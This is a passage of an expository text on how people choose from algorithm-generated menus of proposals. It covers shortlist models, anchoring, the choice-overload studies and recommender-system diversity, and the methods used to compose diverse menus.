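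Doubling the menu from one item to two gains less than three percentage points, which is modest. The gain comes from the algorithm and the person judging differently. The algorithm tends to remove some of the items that would have misled the person, and she catches some of its mistakes. The gain in the formula has a different source, and this one doesn't require the two items to differ in any planned way.

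### When one party is better, and when one copies the other

A person and an algorithm can still do better together than either does alone when their accuracy differs somewhat, and the difference can be much larger if the person is the more accurate of the two. Suppose one has φ = 1 and the other φ = 1.3, so that alone they find the best of three items 66.5 and 74.2 percent of the time. If the person is more accurate, a shortlist of two raises their joint rate to 74.3 percent, slightly above hers alone. If the algorithm is more accurate, the joint rate is only 71.4 percent, which is lower than the algorithm's alone.

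Donahue and colleagues give general limits for two items out of three. The person can be more accurate than the algorithm by a factor of 1.3 in φ, or by 0.3 once her φ is above 1.3, and both limits still leave a benefit. When the algorithm is ahead, they guarantee a benefit only for a lead of up to 1 percent, for φ up to 1, and they rule it out for leads of 0.15 or more at higher accuracies. The reason is that a fairly good algorithm already puts the best item on the shortlist almost every time, so making it better changes little, whereas the person's accuracy affects every final pick. (Their lemma on this point, as printed, favours the more accurate algorithm, but the proof and the surrounding text favour the more accurate person.)

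The assistant may well be better than the head of the clinic at predicting how many patients will respond to a text message, but she knows her own staff and budget. A menu is therefore most useful when the answer depends on what the person choosing knows or wants. When the assistant is far more accurate, a single answer would be right more often than her choice from a menu, but it would leave her with nothing to decide.

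All of this assumes that the person forms her own ranking. Donahue and colleagues model anchoring, the pull of the algorithm's ranking on hers, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The likelihood of her ranking depends on a weighted average of its distance from the true order, with weight 1 − *w*, and its distance from the algorithm's order, with weight *w*. She judges independently when *w* is 0, but when it is 1 she treats the algorithm's order as the truth and departs from it only by accident.

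Full anchoring reverses the result. For every shortlist shorter than the full list, the person and the algorithm together do worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate either is. In the example with three items and φ = 1, full anchoring lowers their success rate from 69.3 percent to 55.2 percent. A fully anchored person has no information of her own to add, and the algorithm's ranking is more likely to be right than wrong, so her slips do more harm than good.

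Partial anchoring can eliminate the benefit. In the same example, the pair succeeds 66.1 percent of the time at *w* = 0.25, slightly below either party alone, and 62.4 percent at *w* = 0.5. In simulations with five items, Donahue and colleagues found a benefit only when the anchoring was weak, the shortlist was short, or both. The same patterns appeared when they replaced the Mallows model with one in which each item has a true value and each party sees it with a bell-shaped error. In some anchored cases, the best shortlist had only one item.

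Showing the items in random order might weaken the anchoring, since the person would no longer see which one the algorithm put first. But the two rankings can also agree too much because both rest on the same information. If the head of the clinic and the assistant both rely on the same misleading report on missed appointments, shuffling the plans won't correct the error they share.

### Later extensions and tests

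*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from shortlists of two to shortlists of any length between one item and all of them. This extension keeps the assumption of equal accuracy and also requires that the algorithm and the person agree on the true order of every item that has some value to the person. The paper then considers cases where the two disagree. In its example, Alice picks the best of three driving routes 90 percent of the time and otherwise mistakes the second best for it. If a map shows her only the best and worst routes, she picks the best every time, because the route she confuses it with is no longer an option.

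When only the best item has any value, the algorithm that helps a person most ranks her favourite first and everything else in the reverse of her own order, so her least favourite comes second. A generator built on this principle would produce menus of very different proposals and achieve an excellent success rate. But it would also make the decision itself, because a menu of one good plan and one absurd one leaves the head of the clinic nothing to decide. The same menu would serve someone with different wants badly. The principle also fails when the items it moves down are nearly as good as the favourite, or when the person's judgement is very poor. In those cases, an algorithm that ranks items as she does helps her more.

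Song and colleagues also consider one algorithm that serves many people. The algorithm that maximises the users' total benefit uses no randomness, but it can leave people with unusual preferences worse off than if they had chosen unaided. If 99 percent of users want one thing and 1 percent want the opposite, it will cater to the 99 percent. In some cases, a little randomness in the shortlist lets everybody benefit, because an occasional unexpected item does the majority little harm and may be what the minority wants.

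*Benefits to Agentic Heterogeneity in Compositional Decision Making*, by the same group (Shahkar, Song and colleagues), tests the theory on language models. One of six open models cut the four answers to an exam question down to three, and another picked from those. Working together tended to help when the two models favoured different wrong answers and to hurt when they favoured the same one. Over all questions, most pairs did worse than their better member. The exceptions were mostly pairs with similar accuracy in which the more accurate model made the final pick, as the theory predicts. Even when a model worked with a copy of itself, which removes any gap in accuracy, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every subject.

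The evidence from people is more indirect. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made decisions with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. On a task about income, participants with three advisers were right significantly more often than those with one (73.7 percent versus 70.6 percent), but those with five did not differ significantly from those with one. On a task about repeat offending, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Getting several opinions on one question is different from choosing among several proposals, so this is only a loose test of either model.

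## Whether more options overload people: shops and recommenders

In the formula for the gain from choosing, a longer menu can waste the chooser's time but can't worsen her pick on average. Since 2000, many psychologists have argued that longer menus can do more harm than that. They call the harm that extra options do to the chooser *choice overload*. If it is common, it supports premise 3, that each added proposal takes attention and makes the chooser less likely to pick the right one.

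Overload might lead people to choose nothing, regret their choice, find choosing difficult, feel less satisfied with what they picked, or pick something that suits them worse. Any of these can happen without the others. The head of the clinic might find ten reminders tedious to compare and still choose the right one, or she might pick the wrong plan out of three without effort and never find out. Difficulty bears on the first half of premise 3, but only the quality of the pick tests the second half directly, and experiments on overload have mostly measured other things.

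### Jam and chocolate

In the best-known experiment, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table of either six or 24 exotic jams in an upscale grocery store, and gave everyone who came over a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. The table with 24 jams attracted more people, but only 3 percent of them used the coupon to buy a jam, compared with 30 percent at the table with six.

In a second experiment, Iyengar and Lepper asked people to choose from six or 30 chocolates. Those who chose from 30 found choosing more enjoyable, but also more difficult and frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7 on average, while those who chose from six rated theirs 6.3. Only 12 percent of those who chose from 30 took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48 percent of those who chose from six.

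The jam result is about shoppers not choosing a jam, which is hard to interpret. A shopper who leaves without jam may have given up, or may have decided that she has enough at home. People who reject every AI proposal often have to write their own version. That takes effort, but the result may match what they want better than any of the proposals would have.

Later attempts to repeat the results failed. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes a version of the jam study with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket. That version used the same menu sizes and found no overload. Greifeneder's attempt with exotic chocolates also found no difference between small and large selections.

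### What an average of zero means

Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined all the experiments they could find, published and unpublished, in a *meta-analysis*, a statistical summary of many studies. The 50 experiments had 5,036 participants and supplied 63 comparisons between a small and a large menu. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, with positive numbers for overload and negative numbers where more options were better. The average was 0.02, far too small for anyone to notice, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

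The results also varied more than chance would explain. When Scheibehenne and colleagues removed the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed at about zero and most of the excess variation disappeared. The typical effect was therefore small, but a few experiments had large effects in one direction or the other.

This pattern led to a dispute over what the average means. The marketing researcher Alexander Chernev and two co-authors published a comment in the same issue of the journal, and the original team responded in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*. An earlier experiment of Chernev's, in which people chose from four or 16 chocolates, shows why an average can mislead. The effect of the larger selection was 0.72 for people without a clear idea of their ideal chocolate and −0.36 for people with one. The average of the two, 0.18, doesn't describe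 either group.

Several other experiments in the meta-analysis split in the same way:

| What people chose from | Menu sizes | Condition | Effect (positive = overload) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | 4 and 16 | Clear ideal in mind | −0.36 |
| | | No clear ideal | 0.72 |
| Pencils | 6 and 30 | Described by 1 attribute | −0.12 |
| | | Described by 6 attributes | 0.81 |
| MP3 players | 6 and 30 | Described by 4 attributes | −0.28 |
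| | | Described by 9 attributes | 0.54 |
| Chocolates | 6 and 30 | No time pressure | 0.08 |
| | | Time pressure | 1.21 |

The groups were small (21 people under time pressure, for instance), so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. But the conditions make sense, because more attributes mean more to read about each option, and a deadline leaves less time to read it. Across the meta-analysis, expertise or firm preferences shifted the effect by about half a standard deviation in favour of the larger menu.

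In their meta-analysis *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) found that overload was more likely when the decision task was difficult, the set of options was complex, people were unsure of their preferences, or people wanted to minimise effort. Once they allowed for these conditions, the overall effect of menu size was significant.

The two meta-analyses conflict less than the dispute suggests. The first shows that we can't predict overload from the number of options alone, and the second gives some idea of when to expect it. Neither supports a general rule that people choose worse when they have more options.

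The second meta-analysis does inherit a problem from the studies behind it. Journals prefer significant results, and small experiments reach significance only when they happen to find large effects. With 20 people in each group, the two averages have to differ by at least 0.64 standard deviations. Even if the true effect were zero, the significant results would differ by 0.77 on average. Most comparisons in the 2010 meta-analysis had 80 participants or fewer in total, and many of those that found overload reported effects between 0.5 and 0.9. Scheibehenne and colleagues also found that published articles reported more overload than unpublished work did. (The jam study had 249 participants and a tenfold difference in sales, so a lucky draw is a less convincing explanation there.)

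Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons developed a correction called *p-curve*, which estimates the true effect from the distribution of significant results. They reanalysed the 2010 data with it and found little support for overload. *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (2025) recommends against using p-curve to test whether a set of studies contains real evidence. This criticism weakens the reanalysis but doesn't refute it, because estimating an effect's size is a different use of the method.

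Counting the people who choose nothing can also miss overload. Suppose a longer menu makes one shopper in ten give up, but another one in ten, who disliked everything on the short menu, now finds something to buy. The share who buy nothing stays the same, although the longer menu overloaded some people. This is a reason to want better tests, such as the one Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022) proposed and were still revising in June 2025. In *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues (2024) treat the conditions for overload as a direction for future research.

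### From jam to proposals

Most of these experiments compared menus much longer than the ones AI systems show. The small menus had seven options on average and the large ones 34. Even if 34 jams were too many, that would be little evidence of whether a mail program should suggest three replies or five.

A few comparisons in the meta-analysis used menus closer in size to the two clinic menus, which had three and ten options. One experiment by Haynes, with 69 participants, used exactly those sizes. The effect was 0.48 towards overload, but Haynes found overload only when he limited the time for deciding. Scheibehenne offered 280 people three or 12 red wines and found a negligible effect of −0.08, in favour of the longer menu. It is therefore not clear that ten options are enough to overload people, at least when they can take their time.

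Some of the conditions that favour overload fit the three plans better than the ten reminders. The head of the clinic can describe each reminder in a line, and she may know from experience what her patients read. The plans have many attributes, she may never have tried any of them, and she has to justify her choice to her staff. Scheibehenne and colleagues report an effect of too many options in an experiment where people knew they would have to justify their choice. She may still cope, though, because there are only three plans.

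The order of decisions also matters. Gao and Simonson found overload when people selected an item before deciding whether to buy it, but not when they decided whether to buy first. Scheibehenne and colleagues explain that someone deciding whether to buy judges how attractive the whole selection is, and larger selections are usually more attractive. Someone who has already selected an item compares it with the alternatives, which are closer in quality on a longer menu. A person who asks an AI assistant for drafts has, in a sense, already decided to take one, while someone who gets an unrequested suggestion mid-sentence has not. If the finding carries over, requested menus can be longer than unrequested ones.

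Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that experiments on overload often failed to control how similar the options were. Adding more jams from one brand to a table probably makes the most attractive ones harder to tell apart. If shoppers then buy less, we can't tell whether 24 jams are too many or the jams are too alike.

Similarity between options could make choosing harder or easier. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s that choosing between attractive options is harder when they are similar. But very different options can also be hard to compare. A nurse on the telephone and an extra evening session have different benefits and drawbacks, so choosing either means giving up something the other offers. A longer menu of such options involves more trade-offs. To find out which effect is stronger, experimenters have to vary the number of options and their diversity separately.

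### Film lists of equal quality

A film recommender makes this possible because it can produce personal lists to order. *Understanding choice overload in recommender systems* (Bollen, Knijnenburg and colleagues, 2010) reports an online experiment in which people received lists of five or 20 films, of lower or higher predicted quality. The researchers asked them how varied and attractive the list was, how difficult it was to choose, and how satisfied they were with the film they chose.

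People found long lists of good films more attractive but also harder to choose from. These two effects offset each other, so people were not necessarily more satisfied with their choice from 20 good films than from five. With 20 films, they also searched for more information and took longer. This supports the first half of premise 3, since choosing from more films took more time and effort, but there is no sign that people ended up with worse films. The list of 20 may have contained many similar films, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more varied list would have been easier to choose from.

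The same research group then varied diversity directly, using the model that predicted the ratings. The model, *matrix factorisation*, learns a few hidden features from many people's ratings. Each film has a score on each feature, and each viewer has a weight for it. The predicted rating is the sum of the scores multiplied by the weights. Suppose there are two features, and a viewer's weights for them are 2 and 1. Films that score (2, 0), (0, 4) and (1.9, 0.2) all get a predicted rating of 4, but the first and third are almost the same, while the second is very different.

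A list can become more diverse without a drop in predicted quality. In *Using latent features diversification to reduce choice difficulty in recommendation lists*, Willemsen, Knijnenburg and colleagues (2011) gave people personalised film lists that differed in diversity but had the same overall predicted attractiveness. People noticed when a list was more diverse and found it more attractive. They also found it easier to compare the films and to choose.

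*Understanding the role of latent feature diversification on choice difficulty and satisfaction* (Willemsen, Graus and Knijnenburg, 2016) reports three follow-up experiments. In the first, which again controlled for the overall quality of the list, greater diversity made the films seem more varied and more attractive, and made choosing easier. The second found that diversity could also increase satisfaction with the chosen film, especially when the list was small. The third compared the diversified lists with standard "Top-N" lists, which contain the films with the highest predicted ratings. People were just as satisfied with their choice from small, diverse lists as from Top-N lists, and choosing took them less effort.

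These are the most direct tests so far of showing people a few different options, and the result is favourable. The result also fits the formula. The model's predictions for two nearly identical films are probably wrong in the same direction, so a viewer gains little by choosing between them.

The Top-N comparison is the most relevant to a designer, because a real generator rarely has many proposals that are both different and equally good. A Top-N list has the highest predicted quality by definition, so making the list more diverse lowers its predicted quality. People were still just as satisfied with small diverse lists and found them easier to choose from, but this doesn't show that they made better choices.

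The viewers in these studies also reported their own satisfaction, which is closer to felt control than to real control. A test of real control would need to give viewers different goals, such as finding a film for a six-year-old or for a horror fan.

Films may also be an unusually easy case. The hidden features come from ratings, so films that differ on them tend to differ in ways that matter to viewers. No assistant has thousands of clinic managers' ratings of plans for shorter waiting times, so it would have to guess which differences matter to the head of the clinic. Willemsen and colleagues qualify their recommendation of small, diverse lists by saying it applies to "at least" films.

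Ferwerda, Graus and colleagues note in *The Influence of Users' Personality Traits on Satisfaction and Attractiveness* that how much diversity people want in a list depends on how much they know about the subject and how strong their preferences already are. This matches the chocolate experiment, in which people with a clear ideal did better with more options. A viewer who wants a particular kind of Italian thriller, for example, has little use for a list with one thriller, one comedy and one documentary.

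### Clicks on longer lists

User studies are small, and people may behave differently when nobody asks them questions. Digital libraries allow a much larger test, because many show a list of related articles next to the one a reader is viewing. *Exploring Choice Overload in Related-Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (Beierle, Aizawa and Beel, 2017) examined 3.4 million recommendations in Sowiport, a search engine for the social sciences. The system chose at random how many articles to show, from one to 15.

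Readers clicked on 0.84 percent of the recommendations when the list had one article, 0.49 percent when it had two, and 0.14 percent when it had 15. Beierle and colleagues suggest that readers might quickly feel overloaded, but the click rate per article would fall even if nobody were overloaded. If every reader wanted at most one article and the extra 14 attracted no further clicks, the rate would drop to 0.84 divided by 15, or about 0.06 percent, which is less than half the actual rate. Total clicks per 1,000 lists rose from 8.4 with one article to 21.4 with 15.

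In *Choice Overload and Recommendation Effectiveness in Related-Article Recommendations*, Beierle, Aizawa and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis with 41.3 million recommendations. The click rate per article fell from 0.41 percent for one article to 0.09 percent for 15. Lists of 15 that received any clicks averaged 1.15 clicks. These figures imply that the share of lists with at least one click rose from 0.41 percent for one article to about 1.2 percent for 15, the opposite of what the jam study found.

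Beierle and colleagues favoured five or six articles because of two other measures, the number of clicks per list that received at least one and the time before the first click. Both grew with the length of the list, but more slowly beyond that point. This looks more like diminishing returns than overload. Readers may have stopped reading after the first few titles, in which case a longer list would neither help nor harm them much. The rise in the time to the first click does show, though, that readers took longer to examine longer lists.

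The library results come from varying the number of articles without controlling how much they differed. Beierle and colleagues also warn that a reader could have seen the same article on several lists, and that some recommendations may have been irrelevant. A click shows only that a title looked interesting, not that the article was the right one.

According to Beierle and colleagues, Kelly and Azzopardi showed people three, six or ten search results per page. People with ten looked at and saved significantly more documents, but those with fewer spent more time on the first results. Oulasvirta and others showed 24 participants either six or 24 results and attributed overload to the number of results. Ten results may well be manageable even if 24 are too many, although the second study was very small.

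The evidence from online shops is mixed. A field experiment with 23,165 customers of two retailers compared long lists of attractive products with lists that started with a few of the most attractive products and continued with less appealing ones. If many attractive products overloaded people, the second kind of list should have helped. The experimenter found no indication that having many attractive products hurt customers' choices, and a further analysis suggested that the two kinds of list worked about equally well by measures of the choice process. The experiment varied the number of attractive products but did not separate the effect of that number from the effect of how similar the products were.

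In another experiment, reported by UCLA Anderson Review, Long, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that as few as three recommendations could be too many. The researchers advise retailers to test which number brings in the most profit. But the most profitable number does not necessarily give the shopper the most control. A shopper may buy a product because it was the only one she saw, and buying nothing after looking at three may be exactly the choice she wanted.

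Premise 3 therefore holds only in part. People do spend more time and effort on longer lists, and this shows up even in the click data. It is much less clear whether they pick the right option less often, because most of these studies had no measure of which option was right. Satisfaction usually stays about the same. Saving effort is a stronger reason for short menus than preventing mistakes.

### The same options in a better order

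If effort is the main problem, a designer can reduce it without removing options. Mogilner and colleagues, whose experiment was part of the 2010 meta-analysis, found that more options lowered satisfaction only when the options were uncategorized. Streaming services sort films into labelled rows. In *Examining Choice Overload across Single-list and Multi-list User Interfaces*, Starke, Sedkowska and colleagues (2022) tested this layout with recipes.

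In one study, 150 people were asked to choose a dinner for four friends, two of them vegetarians. Everyone saw the same 40 vegetarian or vegan recipes, but one group saw them in a single column, another in a grid, and a third in rows labelled salad, vegan, pasta and stew. Since the number and diversity of recipes were the same for everyone, any difference between the groups had to come from the layout.

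People found the grid and the labelled rows easier to use than the column, by a little under half a standard deviation. But they did not find choosing significantly easier, and they were no more satisfied with their recipe. With about 50 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. The labels added little to the benefit of the grid, perhaps because people can recognise a salad without a label.

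Earlier comparisons of layouts are harder to interpret. Starke and colleagues describe an earlier study of theirs in which people were more satisfied with labelled rows than with a grid but found it harder to choose from the rows. The rows came from several algorithms and offered more recipes and more diversity, so these differences may have had little to do with the layout. In a study of films by Jannach and others, people spent longer with labelled rows and were no more satisfied.

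Labels might be more useful for proposals whose differences are hard to see. If the assistant put all ten reminders under the heading "get more patients to turn up", the head of the clinic could read that one line instead of ten messages, remember that hardly anyone misses an appointment, and dismiss them all together. She could also quickly see that no proposal concerned opening hours or follow-up visits, and ask for some that did.

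## What makes a menu diverse, and how to compose one

Two proposals can differ in wording, in content (what somebody would do), in consequences, or in how much the chooser values them. Differences in wording are the easiest to measure but the least useful for judging whether the chooser has a real choice.

Suppose the assistant writes two proposals for the head of the clinic. One is a formal memo that recommends "automated notification of all scheduled attendances at 24 hours' notice". The other is a chatty note about texting everybody the day before. They share hardly any words, but they describe the same action, so they have the same consequences and the same value to her.

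Proposals with different content can also be worth the same, as the ten reminders are when patients already turn up. Even different consequences may not matter to the person choosing. Extra evening sessions could go to skin patients or to heart patients, but a head who cares only about the average wait would be indifferent. Conversely, "open late on Mondays" and "open late on weekdays" differ by one word, but the weekday plan needs five times as many evening shifts.

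A generator can't observe how much the chooser values a proposal, so it has to estimate that value or use another kind of difference as a substitute.

### Balancing quality and difference

Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed a simple method, *maximal marginal relevance*, in 1998 for search results and summaries. It builds the menu one proposal at a time, starting with the best. After that, it gives each remaining candidate *i* the score

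λ · quality(*i*) − (1 − λ) · (similarity of *i* to the most similar proposal already on the menu)

and adds the candidate with the highest score. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 only quality counts.

Suppose the assistant rates one reminder at 0.9, another at 0.88 and telephone triage at 0.7. The reminders have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to triage. The first reminder goes on the menu. At λ = 0.5, the second reminder then scores −0.01 and triage 0.30, so triage is added. At λ = 0.9, the second reminder scores 0.70 and triage 0.62, so the menu has two reminders. The second choice changes at about λ = 0.82, and the method provides no way to tell whether a value above or below that is better for the head of the clinic.

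A *determinantal point process* scores the whole menu at once. The idea comes from physics, where it describes particles that repel each other, and Alex Kulesza and Ben Taskar did much to spread it in machine learning. Each candidate has a quality *q*, and each pair has a similarity *s*. The generator arranges the products *q*ᵢ*q*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ in a square table, and the probability of a menu is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table that belongs to its members. For two proposals this is

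*q*₁² *q*₂² (1 − *s*₁₂²),

which is zero if they are identical. With the numbers above, the two reminders score 0.12 and the better reminder with triage scores 0.39, so the mixed menu is more than three times as likely. A generator can draw a menu at random with these probabilities or look for the most likely one.

If each proposal is an arrow whose length is its quality, and similar proposals point in similar directions, the determinant is the square of the area or volume that the arrows span. The arrow for an exact compromise between two unrelated plans lies in the same plane as theirs, so a menu of all three has zero volume and zero probability. Maximal marginal relevance would compare the compromise only with the plan most similar to it, and might well include it. That would be the right choice for a head who wants a bit of both plans.

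Both methods depend on how the designer measures similarity. If the measure compares words, the memo and the chatty note will look like a diverse menu even if both propose the same thing. Willemsen and colleagues used a better measure in their film experiments, since it came from viewers' ratings.

Search engines can avoid measuring similarity by covering the things a person might mean. "Pandas" can refer to an animal or to a package for the programming language Python. Rakesh Agrawal and colleagues proposed in 2009 to choose results that maximise the chance that at least one of them satisfies the searcher:

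Σ P(*c*) · [1 − Π (1 − *v*(*i*, *c*))].

Here P(*c*) is the probability of intention *c*, and *v*(*i*, *c*) is the probability that result *i* satisfies someone with that intention. The sum runs over intentions and the product over the results on the menu. Suppose 70 percent of searchers mean the package, and each page has an 80 percent chance of satisfying a searcher who means its subject. Two pages about the package satisfy 67 percent of searchers, while one page on each subject satisfies 80 percent. If more than 83 percent of searchers meant the package, two pages about it would be the better menu.

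### Diversity that follows from uncertainty

Coverage treats a result as either satisfying or not. *Expected utility of selection*, which appeared earlier as Arrow's way of measuring freedom, also takes account of how good each proposal is. For a menu *M* and kinds of chooser *w*, it is

EUS(*M*) = Σ P(*w*) · (value to *w* of the best proposal in *M*).

Suppose the assistant has four plans and thinks the head of the clinic is equally likely to be any of three kinds of chooser, who value the plans as follows:

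| | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Plan 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5.67 |
| Plan 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Plan 4 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 |

Plans 1 and 2 have the best averages. Together they give 7 for kind A, 7 for kind B and 4 for kind C, an average of 6.0, which is no more than plan 1 gives alone. Plans 1 and 3 give 7, 7 and 10, an average of 8.0. Adding plan 4 to them raises the average to 8.67, even though plan 4 has the worst average on its own. Adding plan 2 to plans 1 and 3 doesn't raise the average, because nobody prefers plan 2 to plan 1.

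The best menu is diverse only because the assistant doesn't know who is choosing, since the formula doesn't reward difference itself. The similarity term ρ measured overlap among the proposals as a single number, whereas the table also shows which people the proposals overlap for.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, contrast this approach with recommenders that define diversity by product attributes. They also point out that showing the proposals with the highest averages, as many systems do, is best for a person who picks at random.

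### Building the menu one proposal at a time

Trying every possible menu quickly becomes impractical, since there are 161,700 ways to choose three proposals out of 100. A *greedy* generator takes the proposal with the best average, then whichever adds most to it, then whichever adds most to those two. This takes only 297 comparisons. With the four plans, it picks plan 1, then plan 3, then plan 4, and its menu is the best one at every size.

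Greedy selection can go wrong, but only to a limited degree, because expected utility of selection is *submodular*: a proposal never adds more to a longer menu than it adds to a shorter menu contained in it. Plan 2 is worth 5.67 on its own, adds 2.67 to a menu of plan 3, and adds nothing to a menu of plans 1 and 3. For any one kind of chooser, a new plan adds only the amount by which it beats the best plan already on the menu, and the best plan on the longer menu is at least as good as the best on the shorter one. The same therefore holds for the average over all kinds of chooser.

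George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved a guarantee for greedy selection in 1978. It applies when proposals have diminishing returns, an extra proposal never does harm, and no menu has a negative value. Each greedy choice then closes at least 1/*k* of the gap in value between the current menu and the best menu of size *k*. After *k* choices, at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original gap remains, so the greedy menu achieves at least 75 percent of the best value for two proposals, 70 percent for three, and 63 percent (1 − 1/e) for any number.

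Viappiani and Boutilier give an example about laptops, taken from Price and Messinger, in which greedy selection misses the best menu. Half the buyers are video editors who care only about speed, and half are travellers who care only about battery life. Two moderate laptops each score 0.6 on one feature and 0.5 on the other, and two extreme laptops each score 1 on one and 0.05 on the other. In each pair, one laptop is better on speed and the other on battery life. The moderate laptops have the higher average score, 0.55 against 0.525, so a greedy generator picks one of them first, then adds an extreme one, for a menu worth 0.8. The two extreme laptops together would be worth 1.0, and the two moderate ones 0.6.

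Greedy selection can save a lot of time. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011), finding the best menu from 506 products took two days, while an efficient version of greedy selection took 0.93 seconds.

### The best menu is also the best question

When the head of the clinic picks a plan, the assistant learns something about what she wants and can use it for its next proposal. A good menu has plans she is likely to want, and a good question has plans that let the assistant learn the most from her choice. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proves that if the chooser makes no mistakes, the best menu of a given size is also the best question of that size, so a generator doesn't have to compromise between the two.

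The value of a menu as a question is the average value of the best single proposal the generator could make after seeing the pick. For example, a menu of plans 2 and 3 is worth 7.67 to choose from. Kinds A and B pick plan 2, and kind C picks plan 3. If the head picks plan 2, she is kind A or B, and plan 1 is better for those kinds on average (7 against 6.5). As a question, the menu is therefore worth 8.0. Replacing plan 2 with plan 1 gives a menu that is worth 8.0 to choose from.

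This holds in general. If you replace each proposal on a menu with the best proposal for someone who picked it, the new menu is worth at least as much to choose from as the old one was as a question. So if some menu were a better question than the best menu to choose from, replacing its proposals this way would produce a menu that is even better to choose from, which is impossible.

Repeating the replacement also improves a menu quickly, taking 0.05 seconds on the 506 products, but it can get stuck. For example, a menu of plans 3 and 4 is worth only 7.33, yet no replacement improves it, because only kind A picks plan 4, which is their favorite, and plan 3 is the best single guess for kinds B and C.

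The reverse of the theorem is false, because the best question can be a poor menu. In the laptop example, any two different laptops make an equally good question, since either answer reveals what kind of buyer is choosing, but the two moderate ones make a poor menu. The theorem also applies only to the next question, so it doesn't guarantee the best series of menus. And it assumes that people's preferences already exist, although Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often form them while they decide.

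Within those limits, this result favors the chooser. A company that wants to learn about its users gains nothing by showing them a worse menu, if it looks only one pick ahead. The chooser can also stop whenever she likes, because the assistant doesn't have to finish asking before it offers something useful. The assistant doesn't need to ask about imaginary plans either, since some menu of real ones is always at least as informative.

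*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to people denied something, such as a loan, by an automated system. The program shows the person two to four plans for reversing the decision. The person chooses one, and the program updates its estimate of how much effort each step would take them. After a few rounds, the plans require up to 50 percent less effort than those from methods that ignore individual preferences.

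### When the chooser makes mistakes

How much of this still holds depends on the kind of mistake the chooser makes. Viappiani and Boutilier first consider a chooser who picks each wrong proposal with the same small probability, however bad it is. The best menu of *at most k* proposals is still the best question of *at most k*, and submodularity still holds. But adding a proposal can now make the outcome worse, which the formula for the gain from choosing ruled out. Suppose the chance of picking each wrong plan is 10 percent. A menu of plans 1 and 3 is then worth 7.5 instead of 8.0. Adding plan 4 raises this by only 0.07, and adding plan 2 lowers it by 0.23.

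More realistically, people confuse proposals of similar value more often than they confuse good ones with terrible ones. In the *logistic* model, the probability of picking a proposal is proportional to e^(γ*u*), where *u* is its value and γ measures how closely the chooser's picks follow value. At γ = 1, someone choosing between two proposals whose values differ by one point picks the worse one 27 percent of the time.

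Submodularity fails in this model, and the best menu is only nearly the best question. It falls short by at most 0.28/γ for two proposals and 0.46/γ for three. With γ = 1 and plans rated out of ten, that is less than half a point. The bound is small because a person is less likely to pick wrongly when the mistake would lose more. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, with γ = 3, a person choosing between items worth 1 and 0 picks wrongly 5 percent of the time and loses 0.047 on average. With items worth 1 and 0.99, the person picks wrongly almost half the time but loses only 0.005 on average. The average loss is largest of their three cases, at 0.089, with items worth 0.66 and 0.33, where the person picks wrongly 27 percent of the time.

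### Why accuracy seems to conflict with diversity

In *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) argue that the long-assumed conflict between diversity and accuracy in recommenders comes at least partly from how designers measure accuracy. Standard measures add up the value of every item on the list, as if the person would use them all, when she usually uses only one or a few.

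In their example, a viewer wants a romance with probability 0.7 and an action film with probability 0.3. Films of the wrong kind are worth nothing to her, and the values of the right kind follow an exponential distribution, so most are modest and a few are high. If she watched every film on the list, the best list would be all romances, because each romance is worth more on average than any action film. If she watches only one, each additional romance adds less than the one before, and the best long list is 70 percent romances and 30 percent action films, matching the probabilities.

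The *n*th romance adds 0.7/*n* to the expected value of the best film, and the *n*th action film adds 0.3/*n*, where 1 is the average value of a film of the right kind. The best list of ten therefore has seven romances and three action films, and the best list of three has two romances and one action film. But the best list of two has two romances, because the second romance adds 0.35 and the first action film adds only 0.30. Peng and colleagues prove their main results for lists that grow without limit, and a menu of two or three can call for less variety than those results suggest. Dong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about short menus.

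The right mix also depends on how rare outstanding items are. If values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the best long list has about 60 percent romances, because a few films are enough to get close to the maximum. If the distribution has a heavy tail, with occasional films far better than the rest, the share of romances rises above 70 percent. More films of the kind the person probably wants are then worth including, for the same reason that many similar drafts can be worthwhile when hits are rare.

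Peng and colleagues also find cases in which a list should include more of the kind of item that is harder to get right. Suppose a viewer is more likely to want a romance than an action film. If she wants a romance, each one has a 50 percent chance of pleasing her, but if she wants an action film, each one has only a 20 percent chance. A very long list should still have about three times as many action films as romances, because a few romances are enough to please her if she wants one. Peng and colleagues compare this to grocery stores, which give ice cream far more space than milk.

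### Plans that are nearly as good and very different

Planners faced a version of this problem long before recommender systems existed. A computer model could find the cheapest plan for a river or a town, but it left out anything nobody had quantified. In 1979, the engineer E. Downey Brill argued that planners should use such models to produce several good plans that differ as much as possible, an approach that became known as *modelling to generate alternatives*.

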